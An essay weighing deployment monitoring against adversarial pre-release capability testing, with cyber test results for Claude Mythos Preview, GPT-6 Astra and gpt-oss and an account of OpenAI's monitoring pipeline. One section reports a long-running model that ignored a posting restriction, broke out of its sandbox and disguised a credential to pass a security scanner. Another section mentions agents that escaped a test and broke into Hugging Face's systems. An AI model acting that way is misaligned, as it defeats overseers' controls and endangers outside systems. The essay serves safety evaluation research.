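# Whether Monitoring AI Systems in Use Can Replace Adversarial Capability Testing Before Release

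## The two activities and the claim that one could replace the other

Adversarial capability testing means trying, before an AI model is released to the public, to get it to do the most harmful thing it can. Deployment monitoring means software and people continuously reviewing what a model reads, writes and does in use. Large AI developers commonly do some of both. Testing takes expert labour and computing time and can delay a release, and tested models still surprise their developers in use. This raises the question of whether a developer that monitors its models closely enough could do less testing, or none.

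A model that might help someone attack a computer network makes a convenient example of both activities.

### Testing: what could the model do?

Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes good code and can operate a computer. The public version has safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters (often called classifiers) that block suspicious inputs and outputs, and limits on who may use which functions. Testers remove or weaken these safeguards to find out what an attacker could get out of the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call the result a pre-mitigation model. If a developer trains refusal and skill together, there is no pre-mitigation version, and someone has to build a "helpful-only" model for testing. The effort is worthwhile because safeguards fail. Users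 find wordings that get past them, customers remove them by retraining the model through the developer's own service, and a thief who copies the model's files can bypass them altogether.

Testers then equip the model as an attacker would. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, explained in its *Incident Report* that it had run cyber tests with open internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off, to measure the most that models could do. After an accident in July 2026, it began requiring testers to justify internet access case by case. Researchers call all work to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, whether it uses better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, bases the amount of elicitation needed on what the relevant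 adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. The elicitation gap is the further ability that a more determined user could bring out beyond the test result.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such test. The model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and performance was still rising at that limit. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has a foothold.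 The simulated network had no defenders and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against a well-defended target.

Adversarial capability tests are most informative when they are hard enough for the model to fail some of the time. Near-limit testing uses tasks at or just beyond the edge of a model's measured ability, with the tools and time a serious attacker would have. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's model with 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the "Elite" group. That result matters as much as the gain because it shows what the model could not do under Irregular's conditions.

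Developers act on such results through capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the twelve companies with published policies had set thresholds, but only seven had said they intended to elicit their models' full capabilities when testing for them. OpenAI's policy has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them even during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattack because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

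### Monitoring: what does the model do?

Monitoring starts when people begin using a model, usually before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, in which staff train and test a model in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outside people and organisations get access. Production logs are the stored records of real use: requests, answers, the model's written reasoning, and the commands it ran. In the network example, monitors would search these logs for misuse, in which a user asks for help with a break-in, and for misalignment, in which a model breaks into something although nobody asked it to.

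*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system aimed mainly at misalignment. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who are to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Five months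 earlier, the company's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

Evidence about capability contributed to this expansion. When OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it extended monitoring from training runs and evaluations to all use of the model with tools. Anyone who proposes dropping the tests needs to explain what else would prompt such a decision.

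Monitoring also draws on more than the developer's own logs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information it uses: where customers have built a model into their products, how people use it within those products, and what incidents and effects follow. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, someone must also have recorded how many occasions there were for an incident to happen. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to recover this exposure data later if they did not collect it from the start of deployment.

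### An upper bound and a rate

A model's capability is what it can do when someone skilled tries to get it to do it, while its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances, whether or not anyone asked for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having an ability from displaying it. A model may be able to take over a network but almost never attempt it, or may often attempt it and fail. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity lead to predictable differences in how well they do on tasks. A low test score can therefore come from disinclination as well as inability. Formal measurement of propensity is recent. The experiments in that paper covered four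 traits, including risk aversion, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added more.

Adversarial testing seeks an upper bound on capability, the worst that a capable person could make the model do. Monitoring estimates a rate, how often something happens among actual users. For successful attacks on networks the rate is a product:

successful attacks per session = (share of sessions with an attempted attack) × (share of attempts that the model and its safeguards let through) × (share of those that succeed)

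Only the last factor reflects the model's capability, and it reflects only what the people who happened to try could achieve with their skill and effort. In an invented example, ten people attempt an attack across ten million sessions, and the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. Suppose the attempts that get through succeed 3 times in 10, the rate at which Mythos Preview finished AISI's network. Each attempt then has a 3 percent chance of success, so the chance that the logs contain no successful attack is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. An analyst who could see everything in those logs would probably find no successful attack, even though the model can take over a small company's network.

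Capability test results also can't be used to predict how often people will attempt an attack. If a model completes an attack in three of ten laboratory runs, we still don't know how many people will attempt one next month. OpenAI gives a similar caution about Astra's scores on deliberately difficult conversations, noting in the system card that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Testers never quite reach the upper bound they seek. They can prove that an ability exists by eliciting it, but an unsuccessful attempt proves only that this team, with these tools and this much time, did not elicit it. Bowen and colleagues therefore hold that even tests without safeguards only approximate the worst case, and Frontier Model Forum advises leaving a margin for techniques that outsiders will discover after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) builds on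 a 1983 statistical result that limits what clean results can show. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials thus exclude only rates above 1 percent. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring, except that *n* counts only the occasions when the harm could have occurred and the monitor would have caught it. In the invented example, that number is at most ten.

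Capability and propensity can each be measured before or after release. AISI tested capability after Mythos Preview had been announced, by running The Last Ones again on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model. OpenAI measured propensity before releasing Astra, by running it through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counting flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Astra drew about half as many flags as its predecessor.

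| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** (what the model can do) | OpenAI assesses Astra's cyber abilities against its Critical threshold, four weeks before release | AISI repeats its network attack test on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview |
| **Propensity** (what the model tends to do) | OpenAI counts misalignment flags in a simulation based on 54,000 coding tasks | OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra with tools for misaligned actions |

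The dispute is over whether monitoring what a released model tends to do can replace pre-release testing of what it can do.

### Three strengths of the replacement claim

People who suggest that monitoring could replace testing may mean any of three things.

Full replacement is the claim that monitoring makes tests before release unnecessary. For this to be true, dangerous abilities would have to be discovered in use before anyone did serious harm with them, monitors would have to catch nearly every such use, and the developer would have to be able to withdraw the ability afterwards. The last condition rules out open-weight models, because anyone may download their files and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. When a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer still has to choose safeguards for the first day of use. Without a test result to compare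 with its thresholds, it must either give every new model the strictest safeguards or guess which safeguards each one needs.

Partial replacement is the claim that monitoring makes the tests unnecessary for some models or some updates. This requires a dependable way to show, with less work than full testing, that a new model is no more dangerous than one testers have already examined. Frontier Model Forum describes one option, the relative capability assessment, in which a developer compares models on standard benchmarks. For models behind the frontier, it is usually enough that the new model scores consistently below an older one the developer has judged safe, but the inference grows less reliable as a model approaches a threshold. An exemption for updates would have covered the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which on AISI's repeat test finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up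 from 3, and completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before, and AISI concluded that notable jumps can occur without a new model release.

The most modest version of the claim is reduction, in which monitoring lets a developer do less testing before release. A developer that knows from its logs which kinds of attack people attempt, and with which tools, could focus its testing there and test less elsewhere. The Forum's guide says that observing earlier models in use may yield insights about capabilities and about how well safeguards work. Reduction works only if the logs already contain everything the omitted tests would have found, which is doubtful when a new model can do something its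 predecessors could not. The older models' logs would contain no successful attacks that depend on the new capability, and users may never have tried them.

### Where the positions divide

Advocates of relying on monitoring say that the failures that matter appear only in real use, and that effort should go there. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) provides their main premise, that testing before deployment "cannot fully anticipate" behaviour in complex settings. However, the paper supports oversight across the whole life cycle and does not call for an end to tests. Advocates of worst-case testing say that a developer must know what a capable attacker could do with a model before giving anyone access to it, because some harms are irreversible. Advocates of gathering evidence at every stage argue against singling out release, and say that tests, monitoring and outside review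 should run from training onwards.

OpenAI has moved towards the staged approach since July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside evaluators will get access to its internal models and systems.

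Much of the disagreement comes down to questions on which evidence exists:

- Can analysts learn from logs of ordinary use what a model is able to do, when few users attempt anything near its limit?
- Do adversarial tests come close to a model's upper limit, or do they stop well short of it?
- What do tests near the limit cost, and how often do they cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent?
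- What must the operators of a monitor have measured before an absence of alerts counts as evidence of safety?
- Does monitoring cover enough of a model's use, and do people act on its alerts before the damage is done?

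## The case for relying on monitoring after release

People who want to rely more on monitoring argue that whether a model does damage depends on who uses it, with what tools and in what setting, and that testers cannot foresee all of that before release. Real use covers far more situations than any set of tests, and monitoring can continue as users and tools change. Developers and governments have limited staff and money, so on this view they should do more of their safety work after release. Computer scientists, policy researchers and OpenAI have each defended parts of this argument.

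### Harm depends on how people use a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, state the first step of the argument in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Disinformation is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise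 news stories accurately for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also see an advantage in monitoring models that run on a developer's servers. An investigator can compare hundreds of requests from one account with an attack that has already happened, while the model has to judge each request as it comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring technically far easier than building safety into the model. But they added that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well it worked.

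This premise concerns the step from capability to harm. It leaves open how capable a model is, but it shows why a capability result alone cannot settle whether a release is safe. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticise persuasion tests in which participants had little or nothing to lose, in some cases only a £20 bonus that would go to charity. A model that persuades people in such tests may still be unable to talk anyone into a dangerous act.

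The rule allows exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful whoever asks for it. A reply published in May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects the general rule, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The rule has also become harder to apply to cyberattacks. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the harm in an attack comes from how the attacker's own software combines innocent-looking steps. But Claude Mythos Preview carried out all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack itself, so testing that model did reveal something about the danger it poses. This ability also strengthens the case for monitoring, because the logs of such a session would contain the whole attack.

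### What testers fail to foresee

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that connecting AI systems to other tools can expand what they can do in unpredictable ways. Millions of users will connect a model to software that no tester thought of. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how much their applications use tools such as web browsers, as an indication of how far AI systems could operate on their own. Governments could use these figures to decide where to look, but someone would still have to try a new combination of model and tool on a hard task to find out what it makes possible.

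There is better evidence that testers fail to foresee what a model will tend to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which the company had begun using internally on a limited basis. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one instance OpenAI told it to post its results only in an internal channel. The model instead spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public site. In another instance it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

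OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something no one would have approved. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access.

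This is good evidence that close observation finds propensities that tests miss, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring customers' use would do the same. The public posting happened while OpenAI was running the model on a benchmark, so the company was observing a test. The case also involves capability as well as propensity. Earlier models gave up without finding a weakness in the sandbox, and their logs do not show whether they could have succeeded. Testers could have investigated this by instructing those models to break out.

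### More situations, for longer

The volume of use is a strong argument for monitoring when the concern is rare behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites a figure of 18.9 million monthly users for Anthropic's Claude in early 2026. If a model does something harmful, unprompted, in one session in a million, a simulation of 54,000 tasks, about the size of the one OpenAI ran for GPT-6 Astra, would have roughly a 5 percent chance of containing at least one case. If 18.9 million people each had one session a month, about 19 cases would occur every month, and a monitor would have a chance of catching them. Volume doesn't give monitoring the same advantage in assessing capability, because ordinary sessions rarely test it.

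People also change how they use a system over time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, to illustrate uses that emerge only after release. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) observes that clinicians and patients change how they phrase their questions as they get used to a model, so real questions increasingly differ from those in the test set. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that tests before release rest on assumptions about users, and that real use can expose biases those assumptions hid. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting members of the public report problems they believe they have experienced, and combining the reports to look for patterns. These proposals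 all concern everyday performance and propensity rather than capability.

Other industries give some reason to think this kind of monitoring can work. Stein and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of drugs across the population and can add warnings or withdraw a product. They also cite transport safety boards, whose accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. In health care, incident reporting has worked best where it leads to standard corrective action. The drug example also supports testing before release, since manufacturers must run clinical trials before the agency approves a drug.

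Governments are far from having such a system for AI. Stein and Dunlop complained in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that companies release products quickly while information about their use is missing. Users expect privacy, companies guard commercial secrets, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor without well-designed incentives.

### Learning from one release to the next

OpenAI makes a further argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, which depends on whether AI progresses suddenly or continuously. If AI were to go suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, developers could only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release. If progress is continuous, each system is somewhat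 more useful than the last, and a developer can make the next one safe by learning from how people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It also gives people time to adjust to the technology, which no test before release can do. OpenAI had already claimed this benefit in *Our approach to AI safety*.

The argument assumes that successive models are similar in the ways that matter for safety. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". The predecessors of its long-running model stopped when they met a restriction, so years of experience with them would have given little warning of a model that tried to get around restrictions. What OpenAI learned from use prepared it better for that model's second release than for its first.

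### A shift of effort, with testing kept

Omaar (2024) makes the most direct call to move resources to evaluation after release, in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that in Omaar's view tried to identify risky systems solely by assessing them before deployment. She urged government AI safety institutes to shift their focus to evaluating systems already in use, and to track incidents worldwide to decide what to evaluate next. She wanted them to follow the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated commercial facial recognition since 2000. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it found that some algorithms that were good at identifying bare faces did not adapt well to masked ones. NIST found this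 by testing products already on the market, so the example supports repeating tests after release but offers little evidence on whether monitoring could replace them.

None of these writers proposes that developers stop testing capabilities before release. Narayanan and Kapoor say that adversarial testing is not useless. They expect that people will always be able to misuse a model, and want testers to find out instead what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. One of their examples is an AI system that could automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on the victim to concealing the traces. Testers may need better attack tools than they have to provide this early warning. Developers have little incentive to build such tools or do this much elicitation themselves, since they might discover a danger that they cannot remove, so Narayanan and Kapoor want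 outside organisations to take the lead.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two authors, takes a similar position. They oppose government restrictions on which models companies may release, and would rather spend on helping hospitals, power grids and other institutions withstand attacks. But they accept that voluntary evaluations before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time. Stein and colleagues suggest expanding the agreements under which British and American government institutes test models before deployment, so that companies also share data from after deployment. OpenAI, after its experience with the long-running model, wrote that evaluations before deployment "remain essential". Official guidance also treats monitoring as an addition to testing before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that both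 NIST's profile for generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include monitoring in risk analysis.

These authors thus argue only that too little effort goes into what happens after release. They do not call for monitoring to fully replace testing before release, propose a specific plan to reduce that testing, or identify a dangerous-capability test that monitoring has already made unnecessary.

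### Who bears the risk of learning from use

When developers learn from real use, failures may harm people who never agreed to take part. Fortune (2025) reported a related criticism from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. He argued that *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If the developer may release whenever the evidence is unclear, the public bears the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the defences they favour impose a great cost on the rest of society, and they see no legal tool that would make developers pay their share.

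OpenAI replies that a developer can limit exposure by starting with a few employees or trusted users, restricting what the model can reach, and pausing or withdrawing it when problems appear. Mistakes then happen while they are small and the developer can undo them. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that regulators and markets can punish companies that expose the public to too much risk. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But the essay also explains that this may not generalise, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a self-driving car was at fault in a crash. With social media, by contrast, researchers still dispute which harms the products caused, and regulators have been slow to act.

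Staged release works best for unwanted behaviour that shows up in ordinary work, and for harms that someone can reverse. OpenAI's own case meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. The company quickly closed the model's public posting, but other participants in the benchmark contest had already used its method, and a series of later record entries cited it. This did no harm, because the method was a faster way to train a small language model. If the model had published a working attack on widely used software, closing the page would have done just as little to recall it.

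A small group of trusted users also poorly represents the people who might misuse a model. Once access widens, attackers can move faster than other users. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most economic effects of AI to arrive slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they note that an attacker does not have to wait for that process.

Staged release also requires the developer to choose safeguards for the first group of users. OpenAI expects that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even given their benefits, and says it would probably test them in secure, controlled settings. To recognise such a model, the company would have to find out what the model can do before giving people access.

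## The case for testing a model's worst case before release

Advocates of worst-case testing accept that most harm depends on how people use a model. But they plan for the most dangerous person who will use it, and want to know before release what that person could do with it. Their argument has four premises.

The first premise is that some harms cannot be undone, or happen faster than anyone can respond. Once someone has obtained a working attack on widely used software, a monitor's alert comes too late. The premise is weaker for harms that build up slowly. For example, an alert on the second day of a long-running fraud can still cut it short (see "Whether monitoring sees enough and acts in time").

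Second, the risk depends on what the most skilled users can do with a model, rather than the average user, because a single competent group can cause a catastrophe. Millions of ordinary sessions may contain no evidence of what such a group could achieve (see "What logs of ordinary use can show about what a model is able to do").

Third, testers can estimate what that user could get the model to do by giving themselves advantages over the user. They can switch off the safeguards, train the model further, bring in specialists and spend more on computing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) found that tests that alter a model's internals are substantially more rigorous than tests that use prompting alone. The premise fails if attackers find methods that testers lack, or if a model performs below its ability during the test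 (see "Whether adversarial testing finds a model's upper limit").

The last premise is that a test result can still change the release decision. Before release, a developer can delay the model, restrict it, add safeguards or cancel it. Some people doubt that release is the decisive moment (see "The case for gathering evidence at every stage instead of at release"), and the tests take resources and can cause harm (see "What testing near the limit costs and what harm it can do").

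If all four premises hold, monitoring cannot replace the tests, because the developer would learn of a dangerous ability from the event it wanted to prevent.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds. An inability argument claims that an AI system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. It has four steps:

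1. A red team, whose members think as attackers would, lists the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause such an outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. Testers train the system further to do the proxy tasks, for example on demonstrations by people, and it still fails.
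4. The developer argues that the system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

These steps don't depend on how users behave or what a filter catches. If the argument succeeds, the system needs no safeguards or monitoring for that harm. Testing can therefore make some monitoring unnecessary, which is the reverse of the claim that monitoring can replace testing.

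Success on a proxy task proves less than failure does, since the full strategy may need other skills that the model lacks, but developers still have to act on it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out a process in which developers respond when a model can do the proxy tasks, for example by withholding release.

The argument can fail at either of its first two steps. Attackers may think of a strategy that the red team missed, or find a route that avoids the proxy task. The argument will also stop applying at some point, since a developer that keeps improving its models will eventually build one that can do the tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that inability is unlikely to remain their main focus. Once a model can do the harmful task, its developer has to argue instead that control measures prevent the harm or that the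 model reliably avoids causing it. Monitoring is one of those control measures, so it matters most in a safety case after a test has found a dangerous ability.

### Why results with and without safeguards both matter

A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them. A test with safeguards estimates how hard it is to get past them. Bowen and colleagues combine the two results to choose a form of release:

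| | The safeguarded model reliably refuses | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to offer as a service or as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Tests without safeguards find a dangerous ability** | May be safe as a restricted service if the developer protects the model's files from theft | Unsafe to release in any form until the developer strengthens the safeguards |

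Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with models from 2024. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated chemical knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent correctly. They then turned the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with 10 to 15 percent, a difference that knowledge scores alone could not have shown. If a score above 60 percent counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might have been safe to offer as a service. The sample is small, and the researchers present the results as a demonstration rather than a verdict on either model.

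One objection is that a developer needs to show only that a model cannot do a harmful task or that it always refuses to, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result is still useful for planning. Refusal rates for a model that lacks a dangerous capability show whether the safeguards will be ready for a model that has it. Capability results for a well-guarded model show how much damage it could do if its safeguards failed. The argument for measuring capability is the stronger of the two, because people keep finding new ways past safeguards.

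### How OpenAI tested its own open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated misuse risk by measuring how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can retrain a model after downloading it. Before the release, the researchers therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

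"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which did little damage to its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while working on problems. The training material included public question sets, questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which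 the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They kept professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The researchers wanted to know how dangerous the model was in absolute terms and how much it would add to what attackers could already download. To assess the absolute risk, they compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. To assess the added risk, they compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

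Retraining raised the biology scores substantially. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, despite being trained specifically for that. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. But on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

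The cyber training achieved little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. It mismanaged its time, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches, which are general weaknesses that extra security training did not cure. Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, with the formula

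chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for the similarity between repeated attempts. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could afford that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would be likely to attract attention.

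OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the model, and the researchers say their results contributed to the decision.

OpenAI used this inability argument to support a release, but the argument has weak points. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. The finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 is reassuring only if o3 really was below High, and OpenAI had just begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By contrast, the comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain those models. They also warn against relying on added risk alone, because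 a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together cross a dangerous threshold.

Monitoring could not have revealed what gpt-oss could do after retraining, because OpenAI can neither watch nor recall the copies people download. A trial period on OpenAI's own servers would have shown the model refusing dangerous biology questions, but would have revealed little about those capabilities.

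### Claude Mythos Preview

Test results led Anthropic to the opposite decision in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in the company's testing, the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own.

In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. To succeed, it had to run its own code in a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine that lacked some of the real browser's defences. Mythos Preview very reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws and built working exploits. It used four different flaws to run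 code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that unreliably. On Cybench, an older set of security challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran in each of ten trials. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer very informative about frontier models.

Outside groups tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview before its announcement and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. In AISI's results, published after the announcement, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged six fewer steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

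Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* explains that the company gave access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They may use the model only for cybersecurity. Automated monitors look for misuse, but Anthropic chose not to have them block requests, so that the defenders could work freely. Anthropic had vetted these users, and it chose them because of what the tests had found.

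The system card also notes that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company's leaders chose it because of the test results.

Employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and may well have noticed how good it was with code. But monitoring their use could have given Anthropic the same warning only if somebody had asked the model to break into a browser. Opus 4.6's record would have misled anyone trying to predict what Mythos Preview could do with the same crashes. After a general release, attackers would surely have asked it to break into browsers, and a monitor might have flagged the first request, but by then the attacker might already have had a working exploit.

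Withholding one company's model also protects the public only while other developers lack the same ability. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed AISI's network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The restriction gave defenders a head start, as Anthropic says it intended.

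### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that preliminary tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, as Astra can, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal.

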